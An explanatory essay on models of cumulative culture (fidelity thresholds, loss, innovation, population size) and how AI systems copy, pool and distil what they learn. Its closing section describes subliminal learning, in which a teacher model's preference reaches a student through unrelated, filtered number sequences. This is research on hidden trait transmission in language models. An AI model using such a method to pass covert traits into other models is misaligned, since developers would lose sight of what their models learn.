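# Copying fidelity, innovation rate and population size: which limits on cumulative culture AI systems change

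## What do models of cumulative culture measure, and what is the fidelity threshold?

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technology that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples, but much older ways of life depend on it too. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, cite the !Kung San, who can live in the Kalahari only because they know which plants are edible, where to find water, how to track game and how to make arrow poison. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 to contrast humans with other animals, whose traditions do not appear to grow more complex from one generation to the next.

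Since the 1980s, researchers have built mathematical models of how culture changes. Models of cumulative culture explain its growth by three quantities: how faithfully learners copy what others know, how often somebody makes something new, and how many minds take part. These quantities can also be studied in AI systems. The weights of a neural network are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and a computer can copy them without error. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and context. The context is the text the instance is working with, which is lost when the session ends unless a person or program saves it elsewhere. Knowledge can also pass between AI models by distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another.

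### Traits, copying and loss

Tomasello compared the growth of culture to a ratchet, which turns forward but not back. Mesoudi and Thornton break cumulative culture into four steps. An individual or group produces a new or altered behaviour; others learn it from them; the behaviour improves performance on some measure, such as the sharpness of a blade; and the sequence repeats, each round improving on the last. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat has improved on the practice, so it does not count as cumulative culture. Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a bird that had learned a route flew it with a naive partner, and the experimenters then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of the pair with a new one. After five generations, the routes were shorter than those of birds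 that had flown alone or with the same partner throughout.

In most of these models, the unit of culture is the trait, which can be a tool, a technique or an idea. Transmission fidelity is how accurately a trait passes from one learner to the next, and the loss rate is how often traits disappear from a whole population. Poor copying can cause losses, but when an apprentice botches a design, the population loses it only if nobody else still has it.

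In the field's most influential model, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004, each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. Occasionally a lucky guess or error produces something better than the original. A larger population makes more attempts, and Henrich concluded that a population below a certain size cannot sustain complex skills because of copying errors. He applied the model to Tasmania, where people lost complex tools. Many researchers suspect that demographic change caused this loss. When people think alike or repeat each other's work, a group has fewer independent innovators than members. The effective population size is the number of independent innovators that would produce the same results as the actual group.

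A culture's repertoire is in a steady state when it gains and loses traits at the same rate, so its size stays roughly constant. If the repertoire keeps growing without reaching a steady state, it is in a runaway regime. Human culture is the known case. A second would be growth that keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI systems.

Why should copying matter more than inventiveness? The usual answer, as Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, put it, is that the more a culture has accumulated, the more there is to rediscover when transmission fails. Their own model shows the mechanism for a single trait. Let the best length of a spear be a number between 0 and 1. A low-fidelity learner looks at the spears that others have made and forms an estimate

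(m × what others believe + v × the learner's prior guess) / (m + v),

where m is the number of spears observed and v is the weight of the learner's prior guess, counted in imaginary observations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that experienced makers have settled on 0.9, that novices would guess 0.5, and that m is 8 and v is 2. The average novice then arrives at 0.82. The next generation, learning from this one in the same way, arrives at about 0.76. A fifth of the distance from the naive guess disappears at every step, and the spear drifts back to what anybody would have made unaided. A high-fidelity learner takes over the estimate of 0.9 itself, by instruction for example, and whatever that learner then finds out by trial and error is a net gain. Montrey and Shultz confirm that only this second form of learning, combined with individual learning, improves the average trait over time.

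Researchers dispute whether cumulative culture needs high-fidelity copying when tools are simple and it is easy to see how they are made. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) found that baskets improved along chains of makers who could only inspect earlier baskets and copied them rather loosely. In *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, Lucas, Kings and colleagues had 624 people make marble carriers and found that teaching gave an advantage with pipe-cleaner carriers, whose joints are hard to see, but not with folded paper ones.

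### Lewis and Laland's simulation

Many models find a fidelity threshold, a level of fidelity below which a population loses traits too fast for culture to accumulate. The best-known demonstration is Lewis and Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012). Tomasello and others had long argued that accurate copying set humans apart, but according to Lewis and Laland, nobody had formally tested the link between fidelity and cumulative culture, or compared the effects of fidelity with those of various kinds of innovation.

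Their model follows the repertoire of a whole group and ignores who in the group knows what. Up to 10 traits can appear from nothing; these are the seed traits. Each run begins with two of them, drawn at random, and then a series of events takes place, one at a time. Every event is one of four things:

- Novel invention, with probability r₁: the group acquires a seed trait.
- Combination, with probability r₂: two existing traits join to make a new one, as when somebody fixes a stone point to a wooden shaft.
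- Modification, with probability r₃: somebody refines an existing trait and so adds a variant of it.
- Loss, with probability r₄: one trait vanishes from the group.

The innovation rate, how often new traits appear, is the sum of three rates. The old trait normally survives when somebody modifies or combines it, so creating a new trait enlarges the repertoire. Traits that share a seed cannot combine, which limits what combination alone can produce from 10 seeds, but modification is not limited in this way. Lewis and Laland also ran the model with 20 seed traits and obtained qualitatively similar results.

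Each seed trait starts with a utility between 0.75 and 1. A combination takes the higher utility of its two parents, and a modification takes that of its single parent. A small random amount is then added or subtracted, so a new trait can be less useful than the one it came from. Less useful traits are more likely to be lost, which Lewis and Laland justify by citing evidence that people and other animals prefer to copy successful individuals. Even so, some rather poor traits persist when loss is low and modification is frequent.

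In the main set of runs, the four probabilities add up to 1. Lewis and Laland varied them in steps of 0.1, keeping the loss rate between 0.2 and 0.7 and the other rates above zero. This gives 56 settings and, with 10 replicate groups for each, 560 runs of 5,000 events. Over the last 1,000 events of each run, they averaged the number of traits, the number of lineages (families of traits built from the same seeds), the traits' utility and their complexity (the number of seeds and modifications that went into each trait). They then combined these averages into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the dimension along which a set of measurements varies most. The score captures 67.3 per cent of the variation. A high score means many complex traits, some of them very useful.

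Culture accumulated only when the loss rate was 0.5 or lower. Above 0.5, some groups went through periods with no traits at all. At 0.5, culture accumulated to a limited extent, and as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the number of traits and lineages, their complexity and their utility all rose sharply. Lewis and Laland found that at even lower loss rates, culture was almost certain to accumulate as long as some traits were combined or modified.

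They then asked how much of the variation in the score each rate explains when taken by itself:

| Rate | Direction of effect on the score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | lowers it | 75 per cent |
| Combination | raises it | 30 per cent |
| Modification | raises it | 10 per cent |
| Novel invention | no significant effect | – |

The shares add up to more than 100 because when one rate goes up, at least one of the others must come down. The figure for modification needs extra caution because Lewis and Laland doubt that its effect is linear. The most complex traits appeared at intermediate rates of both combination and modification. That makes sense, because if nearly all of a group's creative events are of one kind, few can be of the other.

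Lewis and Laland note that the weak effect of novel invention fits what historians of technology have said about the myth of the heroic inventor. They also concede that their model excludes such inventors by assumption, since nobody in it can create a complex, highly useful trait from scratch. With only 10 seeds to find, a group also soon runs out of things to invent. The result therefore applies only to the discovery of simple starting points. It doesn't show that new ideas in general matter little, because combination and modification are also forms of innovation.

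### The threshold as a ratio

The threshold loss rate of 0.5 is about where loss equals total creation. Creation adds a trait with probability 1 − r₄ and loss removes one with probability r₄, so the expected change in the number of traits per event is at most (1 − r₄) − r₄, or 1 − 2r₄. This is zero when r₄ is 0.5. At a loss rate of 0.4 it is 0.2, which adds up to as many as 1,000 traits over 5,000 events. At 0.6 the repertoire shrinks until almost no traits remain.

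Some of this creation may add no new traits, though. If a group cannot gain a seed trait it already has, novel invention adds nothing once all 10 are present, and sustained growth requires combination and modification together to outpace loss. One can count how many of the 56 settings meet that stricter condition.

| Loss rate | Largest expected gain per event | Number of settings | Settings where combination plus modification exceed loss |
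|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.6 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The count is rough because it ignores the limits on combination, but it matches the published pattern well. No setting qualifies at a loss rate of 0.5, some do at 0.4, and nearly all do at 0.2. It would also account for two of Lewis and Laland's runs, both with a loss rate of 0.4. In these runs, the number of events per unit of time rises with the number of traits, because a larger repertoire offers more to lose and more to build on. With novel invention at 0.1, combination at 0.2 and modification at 0.3, the number of traits grew exponentially. With novel invention at 0.3, combination at 0.1 and modification at 0.2, it levelled off at a few dozen. Total creation is 0.6 in both, but combination and modification sum to 0.5 in the growing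 culture, above the loss rate, and only 0.3 in the stagnant one. Lewis and Laland also conclude, more generally, that the type of creativity decides whether a culture with low loss keeps growing.

The threshold therefore depends on the ratio of loss to creation, and a group can cross it by losing fewer traits or by creating more. Suppose that a group creates 4 traits a year and loses 6. Loss makes up 0.6 of all events, and the culture shrinks. To bring that share down to 0.4, the group could copy more carefully until it loses only about 2.7 traits a year. It could also keep losing 6 and create 9, so long as enough of the 9 are combinations and modifications. The main runs can't separate these two routes, because loss and total creation always sum to 1 in them. A regression on total creation would explain exactly the same 75 per cent of the variance as the regression on loss. The published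 ranking compares loss with each creative rate separately, which favours loss. A fall in loss always improves the balance between loss and creation, whereas a rise in combination may come at the expense of modification and leave the balance unchanged.

Lewis and Laland acknowledge that their result might be attributed to overall creativity, so they ran a second set of simulations in which all four rates varied independently. These covered fewer values because they took more computing. The four strongest effects in the regression were the loss rate or interactions that included it, and Lewis and Laland conclude that the importance of loss is not an artefact of requiring the rates to sum to 1. This reply is fair but limited, because an interaction with loss means that the benefit of a creative rate depends on how much the group is losing, as one would expect if the ratio between the two were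 decisive. In the second set, modification also had a larger effect than combination, reversing their earlier order, and their interaction had a larger effect than either alone. The evidence that loss matters most is therefore stronger than the evidence that combination matters more than modification. Neither finding rules out that more innovation could carry a culture over the threshold, and in their conclusion Lewis and Laland describe the critical quantity as loss relative to the other processes.

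### What the loss rate stands for

Lewis and Laland's simulation uses the rate at which a group loses traits as a proxy for fidelity, without modelling individual learners or copying. The proxy is based on *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010), which established that a trait's lifetime in a population rises exponentially with the fidelity of transmission. A small gain in fidelity therefore makes a trait last much longer, so the group loses traits less often. Lewis and Laland repeat this analysis in a supplement to their paper.

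Population size drops out at the same step, although it also affects loss. In Enquist and colleagues' work, the lifetime of a trait rises more steeply with fidelity when the population is larger. A low loss rate may therefore mean that learners copy well, or that so many people hold each trait that a few bad copies do no harm. The simulation cannot separate these cases. The lowest loss rate that Lewis and Laland tried was 0.2, so the simulation also does not cover almost perfect copying, for which other models provide formulas.

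For the same reason, the 0.5 does not mean that culture begins to grow once learners copy correctly half the time. In models where fidelity is a separate parameter, the threshold can be much higher. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which follow the evolution of brain size and social learning together, large brains and social learning evolve under a wide range of conditions only when fidelity exceeds 0.85, even when social learning is already widespread at the start. If the population instead begins with individuals who learn mainly on their own, which is more plausible, the threshold rises to nearly 100 per cent. The simulations set a harder test than Lewis and Laland's model, because the capacity for social learning has to evolve before culture can accumulate. In 2012, Lewis and Laland noted that there were no data on the fidelity of different forms of social learning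 in humans or any other animal, so it was not known where real species stood.

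## What happens in the models when copying becomes almost perfect?

The lowest loss rate in Lewis and Laland's simulation is 0.2, at which one event in five still removes a trait. Error-free copying of weights may put AI systems far below that. Extrapolating from the simulation suggests that reducing loss from 0.2 to zero matters less than reducing it around the threshold. Lowering the loss rate from 0.4 to 0.2 triples the largest expected gain, from 0.2 to 0.6 traits per event. Removing loss altogether would raise it only to 1, because no event can add more than one trait. In other models that cover near-perfect copying directly, the final reduction in loss also adds little to the speed of growth, but it can greatly affect how large a repertoire becomes and how complex a single trait can be.

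### Why copying alone does not produce exponential growth

Historical records of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries show that culture can grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, modelled how creativity and cultural transmission could produce this growth. They concluded that transmission cannot generate exponential growth on its own, since it only preserves what people have already made. A population that copies perfectly and creates ten traits a year has 1,000 traits after a century and 2,000 after two, which is linear growth. For exponential growth, culture has to make people more creative, so that a larger repertoire leads to more new traits per year.

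A simplified equation shows how this works. It is an illustration, not the model that Enquist and colleagues used:

dx/dt = a + bx − lx

*x* is the amount of culture and *dx/dt* is how fast it changes. People create *a* new traits per period without help from culture, each existing trait adds *b* new traits per period, and the population loses a share *l* of its traits per period. *a*, *b* and *l* are constant. If *b* is zero, culture levels off at *a/l*, where gains equal losses. If *l* is also zero, culture grows by *a* per period forever. If *b* is greater than *l*, growth is exponential, and once *x* is large enough to make *a* negligible, culture doubles every 0.693/(*b* − *l*) periods. With *b* at 0.05, the outcomes are as follows.

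| Loss rate l | What happens to the amount of culture |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | levels off at 20 × a |
| 0.06 | levels off at 100 × a |
| 0.05 | grows by a each period |
| 0.04 | doubles about every 69 periods |
| 0.02 | doubles about every 23 periods |
| 0.004 | doubles about every 15 periods |
| 0 | doubles about every 14 periods |

The fidelity threshold in this equation is the point where l equals b, so it depends on the balance between loss and creation, as it does in Lewis and Laland's simulation. Better copying shortens the doubling time most just past that point. Cutting loss from 0.04 to 0.004 makes culture double more than four times as fast, but eliminating the remaining loss shortens the doubling time by only about one period. Further large gains have to come from b. If b rises to 0.1 while l stays at 0.004, the doubling time falls to 7 periods. Lowering l by 0.01 has the same effect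 on growth as raising b by 0.01, but l cannot fall below zero.

The small remaining loss still adds up over time. After 100 periods, a culture without loss is about one and a half times as large as one that loses 0.4 per cent of its traits per period. Doubling b makes a culture about 150 times as large over the same 100 periods.

Many researchers consider the evolution of cultural transmission the main genetic bottleneck in the origin of human culture, because natural selection cannot favour an ability to copy when there is nothing to copy. Enquist and colleagues conclude that individual creativity may have increased first, since a population of creative individuals may hold enough knowledge to make copying beneficial. Lewis and Laland instead consider loss the most important factor, but the loss rates they tested fell on both sides of the threshold that determines whether culture grows at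 all. Their simulation also has a counterpart to b, because combinations and modifications build on existing traits.

### Steady states and what moves them

Some models with constant rates do not allow exponential growth. In Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman's model in *Game-Changing Innovations* (2016), the repertoire eventually reaches a steady state. They wanted to explain why the archaeological record of stone tools shows long periods of little change between bursts of new technology. Part of their answer is that some inventions change the rates of cultural evolution, but the formulas below hold those rates fixed.

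In *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015), new tools arise in three ways. Major inventions, called lucky leaps, appear without building on existing tools. Each major invention makes a number of minor tools useful, as a fishing net creates a use for weights to sink it. Two major inventions can also combine into a new tool. The group may lose any tool at any time step, with a probability that falls as the population grows. When a major invention disappears, the tools that depend on it disappear too.

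Let N be the number of people, p the probability that one person makes a major invention in a time step, and k/N the probability that the group loses a given tool in that step. The group then gains pN major inventions per step and, when it has n of them, loses nk/N. Gains and losses balance when

n = N²p/k

Population size therefore counts twice. More people make more inventions, and they also keep more inventions alive.

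The number of combinations follows from n. Each new major invention can combine with the n that already exist, and a share c of these combinations is useful, so the group gains cpNn useful combinations per step. It can lose a combination on its own or together with the major invention it depends on, which doubles the rate of loss to 2k/N. At the steady state, the number of combinations is therefore

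cn²/2 = cN⁴p²/(2k²)

The number of combinations scales with the square of the number of major inventions. If every combination is useful, a group with 100 major inventions has about 5,000 combinations, and it loses an average of 50 of them when it loses one major invention. The number of minor tools changes in proportion to the number of major inventions.

| Change | Major inventions at the steady state | Combinations at the steady state |
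|---|---|---|
| Double the population, N | × 4 | × 16 |
| Double each person's invention rate, p | × 2 | × 4 |
| Double the loss parameter, k | × ½ | × ¼ |
| Halve the loss parameter, k | × 2 | × 4 |

These formulas are suitable only for proportions. For a published run with 20 people, they give about 2,600 tools, but the simulated repertoire settled near 480. The formulas omit one step of the 2015 model, in which a major invention can vanish immediately after someone makes it. This may not explain the gap, because Kolodny and colleagues describe such losses as rare.

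Even the proportions are approximate. If most tools are combinations, splitting a group into two halves that never meet should reduce the total to about an eighth. When Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated such a split in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a single group of 50 had about 40,000 tools and two separate groups of 25 had about 8,000, which is a fifth. They warn that the relationship between population and repertoire is highly sensitive to the details of the model. They also assumed the protective effect of population, which they took from earlier models that simulate transmission between individuals.

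In this model, reducing loss raises the level at which growth stops but does not speed up invention. Suppose a group starts with no major inventions and makes one per period.

| Chance of losing each invention, per period | Inventions after 100 periods | After 1,000 periods | After 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 per cent | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

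The benefit of near-perfect retention depends on how long a culture has to make use of it. If the culture invents at a constant rate, eliminating the last 0.1 per cent of loss leaves it with 5 more inventions after 100 periods and 9,000 more after 10,000.

### Growth without loss

If k is zero, the formula for the steady state divides by zero, and there is no level at which gains and losses balance. Kolodny and colleagues give separate formulas for this case. Starting from an empty repertoire, after t time steps the group has

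- pNt major inventions, and
- ½c(pN)²t² useful combinations of them.

The number of major inventions grows linearly with time, and the number of combinations grows with the square of time. Both grow without limit but not exponentially, which supports the claim that good retention is not enough for exponential growth. The formulas also assume that the group tries every possible combination as soon as a new major invention appears, so testing never slows growth.

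Exponential growth appears when combinations can become parts of new combinations. In one of the 2015 simulations, Kolodny and colleagues removed loss and let major inventions combine with existing combinations as well as with each other. The repertoire of a group of 100 people then grew exponentially and soon consisted mostly of combinations. If every combination is useful, a new major invention can combine with every tool the group already has, so the repertoire slightly more than doubles each time one appears. A group with 10 tools ends up with 21, and the next major invention brings it to 43. Existing culture therefore adds to the rate at which new culture appears, as b does in the simplified equation.

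In the formulas without loss, N and p occur only as the product pN, so 1,000 people who each make a major invention with probability 0.001 per time step are equivalent to 100 people who do so with probability 0.01. Both groups average one major invention per step. With loss, at the same value of k, the larger group has ten times as many major inventions at its steady state and a hundred times as many combinations, because its tools are harder to lose.

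It follows, though Kolodny and colleagues do not say so, that when nothing is ever lost, a large population still produces more inventions but is no longer better at preserving them. Doubling the population then has exactly the same effect as doubling each member's inventiveness. A steady state that depends on the second or fourth power of population size is a poor guide to such a culture, because part of that exponent comes from preventing losses that no longer occur.

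### Perfect copying is not the same as zero loss

The inference depends on zero loss, which perfect copying does not guarantee. In *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution*, Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2025) model a population of constant size in which a learner copies every trait of the person they learn from. They chose this assumption for mathematical convenience and call it unrealistic, but it makes the model a useful test of perfect copying. When a person in the model dies, a newborn who knows nothing replaces them. If everyone with a trait dies before anyone learns it from them, the population loses that trait.

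The number of traits in this model therefore stays finite and follows a sawtooth pattern over time. It climbs steadily, collapses almost to zero at an unpredictable moment, and begins to climb again. Wakano and colleagues explain this using the mathematics of epidemics. A trait spreads by contact, as an infection does, and disappears when nobody carries it. Because learners copy everything at once, the same people come to hold all the older traits, so a run of deaths that eliminates one of these traits also eliminates the others.

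If people learn from somebody twice in an average lifetime, the model's rates imply that a new trait lasts on average for about 7 lifetimes in a population of 10, 31 in a population of 20, and 5,800 in a population of 50. These averages include the many traits that die with their inventor. Larger populations therefore keep knowledge for much longer, even though every act of copying is perfect in all three. A population of 50 would already keep a typical established trait for longer than our species has existed, which is more protection than anybody needs.

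Whether population size still matters for preserving knowledge therefore depends on how long copies last as well as how accurate they are. A written text can outlast the person who made it, so a death need not remove any knowledge. But a copy held only in someone's head is lost when they die, however accurate it is. Similarly, what an AI instance works out in its context is lost if nobody saves it, because even a perfect copy of the weights does not contain it.

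Groups can also lose knowledge because they stop using it. In another set of simulations from 2015, Kolodny and colleagues turned off random loss but let the environment change from time to time. Each tool had only a 10 per cent chance of being useful in a new environment, and the group gradually lost the tools that weren't useful. Better copying does not prevent this kind of loss, because copying mistakes don't cause it. A group can avoid it only by keeping a record of knowledge it doesn't currently need.

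### Why long messages need higher fidelity

In the models so far, learners either acquire a trait or do not. But many skills and texts consist of many elements, all of which have to be copied correctly. If learners copy each element correctly with probability q, and errors occur independently, they copy all C elements correctly with probability q^C. At 99 per cent accuracy per element, they copy 100 elements without error 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 elements about once in 23,000 attempts.

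| Accuracy per element | 10 elements | 100 elements | 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows messages to be ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the returns to better copying do not diminish in the way the doubling times suggested. An improvement from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent makes almost no difference to a message of 10 elements, but for one of 1,000 elements it turns a likely failure into a likely success. Better copying therefore keeps helping a culture that passes on longer and longer messages, well after it has stopped helping one made up of many simple traits.

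*Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems* (Andersson, 2013) applies this reasoning to culture. It adapts a type of model that biologists use for viruses and early life, in which copying errors are too common to ignore. Each person in the model holds one version of a trait, and the version's complexity, C, is the number of its components. Newcomers prefer to learn from people with more complex versions, on the assumption that complexity makes more things possible. They acquire a version with probability q^C and otherwise get nothing. Those who succeed occasionally add or remove a component.

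Fidelity sets a limit on the complexity that the population can retain over time. Andersson calls it the glass ceiling and gives the formula

critical complexity = −1/ln q

where ln is the natural logarithm. When q is close to 1, this is approximately 1 divided by the error rate. It comes to about 20 components at 95 per cent accuracy, 100 at 99 per cent and 1,000 at 99.9 per cent. A trait of exactly this complexity survives a single act of copying 37 per cent of the time, whatever the value of q. In Andersson's simulations, average complexity settled at only about 0.36 times the predicted value, but it rose with fidelity as the formula predicts.

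The limit can also prevent a population from improving its fidelity. Biologists call the corresponding problem in early life Eigen's paradox. Without stabilising enzymes, selection can retain an RNA sequence of about 100 base pairs, but a sequence coding for an enzyme that improves copying would have to be much longer. Andersson suggests that early culture faced similar constraints. Apprenticeship and organised teaching improve copying, but they are themselves complex traits that people have to pass on.

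### High fidelity does not by itself make culture stable

In Andersson's simulations, high-fidelity copying was not enough to keep complex traits in place, although researchers typically credit it with making culture stable. Nothing visible happens when a population reaches the glass ceiling. People with even more complex versions of a trait remain the most attractive role models, so the whole population can drift past the limit. Fewer and fewer newcomers then succeed in learning the trait, and the number of people who can teach it shrinks until, by chance, none are left and the trait is lost. Stronger preferences for complexity make these crashes more frequent, and weaker preferences only delay them.

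Better copying raises the limit on complexity but does not remove it. If added complexity keeps being useful, selection pushes the population up to the new limit, where it can still crash. Only traits whose usefulness stops increasing before they reach the limit are safe. Andersson contrasts picking up turtles, which leaves little room for improvement, with hunting rabbits, where extra skill and equipment continue to help for much longer. The result applies to any fidelity below 100 per cent. At exactly 100 per cent, the formula gives no limit and no learner fails, so this kind of crash cannot happen. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* argues more generally that fidelity should be separated from stability, and that a general capacity for faithful imitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for traditions to emerge.

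Population size plays a different part in Andersson's model than in Kolodny and colleagues' formulas. Once a group is larger than a few dozen people, adding more has little effect on the complexity it can sustain, which depends almost entirely on fidelity. A larger population again protects knowledge against loss, though. Crashes are rarer because a large pool of possible teachers is less likely to run out by chance.

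The simulated traits did stabilise when Andersson allowed some failed copies to produce a simpler version that still works. In the basic model, a failed attempt leaves the learner with nothing. With 100 people and 95 per cent accuracy per component, having 5 per cent of failures produce a simpler version was enough, even under a preference for complexity so strong that the trait had crashed repeatedly without the change. The simpler versions keep part of the population below the ceiling, where the trait is easy to pass on, and people can build it up again from there. In a group of 10, a much larger share of failures had to leave something usable.

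Andersson thinks that human teaching works this way. Teachers often arrange a craft as a series of steps, each building on what the apprentice can already do, so an apprentice who never finishes still has a useful skill. How much such protection a trait needs depends on its structure. One misplaced part may stop a car engine from working, whereas somebody who learned to drive imperfectly can usually still drive.

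## How exactly do AI systems copy what has been learned?

Andersson's limit on complexity disappears only when fidelity reaches 100 per cent, which no human teacher achieves. Computers achieve it whenever they copy a file, including a file of a neural network's weights. But copying a file cannot combine what several models have learned or move a model's knowledge into a model with a different design. For those purposes, developers use less exact methods, which are averaging weights, training one model on the outputs of another, or giving a model text to read.

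### Copying weights

A model with 9 billion weights at two bytes each is an 18-gigabyte file, however much its training cost. Computers check transfers for errors and resend anything that arrives damaged, so the thousandth copy is identical to the first. An accuracy of 99.99 per cent per element, which was good enough for a message of 1,000 elements, would leave about 900,000 weights wrong.

A model's weights are copied as a whole, so a copy includes the model's errors and bad habits along with its skills, but nothing from the context of any instance. The copied weights work only in a network with the same architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that determines what each weight does.

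The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, considers exact copying a basic advantage of digital computers over brains. He compares digital computers with an analog computer that, like a brain, learns to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. Such a machine could run on very little power, but its knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed. A newer machine could acquire that knowledge only by mimicking the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". A digital model can run on any suitable hardware, which in Hinton's view makes it immortal.

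### Pooling what parallel copies learn

Hinton also argues that thousands of identical models can each study different data and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. He says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

In data-parallel training, a standard way to train large models, each copy of the model processes its own batch of data and computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The system averages the gradients and makes the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one copy had processed all the data in that step. But at every step the copies have to exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights, which requires very fast connections between machines.

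Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the copies work alone for longer. All copies start from the same weights, θ. Each trains on its own share of the data for H steps and arrives at its own weights, θᵢ. The system then averages the differences across the k copies,

Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

and uses Δ to update the shared weights, from which every copy starts the next round. With the simplest update rule, the new shared weights are just the average of the θᵢ. Douillard and colleagues got better results from a rule that also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

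The main experiment started from a model with 150 million weights that had already trained for 24,000 steps. Eight copies of it trained on web text for another 64,000 steps and were averaged every 500 steps. The results are in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| Method | Data used | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
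| Eight copies, averaging at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, averaging every 500 steps (DiLoCo) | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

Training one copy for eight times as many steps lowered perplexity by 1.51. Spreading the same work over eight copies with DiLoCo lowered it by 1.21, about four-fifths as much, in an eighth of the time. Averaging the copies every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

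More copies soon stop helping, however. Sixteen copies reached a perplexity of 14.91, and 64 copies, with four times as much data, reached 14.96. This may be partly because averaging dilutes what only one copy learns. If one copy in eight learns a fact that raises one of its weights by 0.8, and the other seven leave that weight unchanged, the average rises by only 0.1. Dilution did not seem to hurt prediction overall, since giving each copy a different kind of text led to about the same final perplexity as dividing the text at random. But perplexity is an average over a great deal of text, so it would barely change if a few rare facts were lost.

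In DiLoCo, fast copies have to wait for slow ones. A Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects updates from whichever copies are ready, one fragment of the model at a time, and gives more weight to updates from copies that have processed more data. With eight copies, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on standard tests as models trained with conventional data parallelism. Some waiting still helped. When the copies ran at different speeds, the average score on image tasks was 25.7 if the program went ahead as soon as one copy was ready and 37.6 if it waited for all eight. Adding a short grace period for slower copies to the first approach raised its score to 37.0.

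### Where weight sharing ends

In all these experiments, the copies share an architecture and a starting point. Averaging two weights makes sense only if both serve the same function, and in networks that started from different random numbers they usually don't. If the architectures differ, many weights have no counterpart. A model with a new architecture therefore has to learn from its predecessor's outputs or from text, which Hinton considers slow and painful.

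Averaging also usually takes place during training. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so conversations do not change them. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, can still learn from experience without changing their weights, by keeping records that later instances can read. According to *CoMIC* (2026), they condense long histories, reflect on failures, and extract insights and reusable workflows from past attempts. *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes the memory of most such systems as confined to a single agent, in "isolated memory silos", so most of this learning does not spread to other agents.

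Hinton's argument therefore holds for copies that train together, but not for the millions of instances that people use every day. Anything one of these instances works out can reach the weights only if the developer collects it and trains on it later.

### Distillation

Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so teacher and student can have different architectures. The student can train on hard labels, which are text the teacher has written, or on soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a hard label gives the student only the token that came up, while a soft label gives it all three probabilities.

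Training with soft labels reduces a measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities, such as

D = Σ p × ln(p/s)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, s is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the student's probabilities in the example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, D is about 0.085. It is zero when the two sets match.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used both methods with Pythia, a family of small language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In their soft-label experiments, the student wrote a text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities at every position. Soft labels transmitted a preference in fewer training steps than hard labels did. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, had about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000.

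Distillation does not copy everything a model has learned. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small student models tend to make things up and often fail on rare knowledge. Distillation can also copy more than the developer intended.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data unrelated to them, and they named this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train the student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but doesn't get the instruction about owls. When the researchers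 ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

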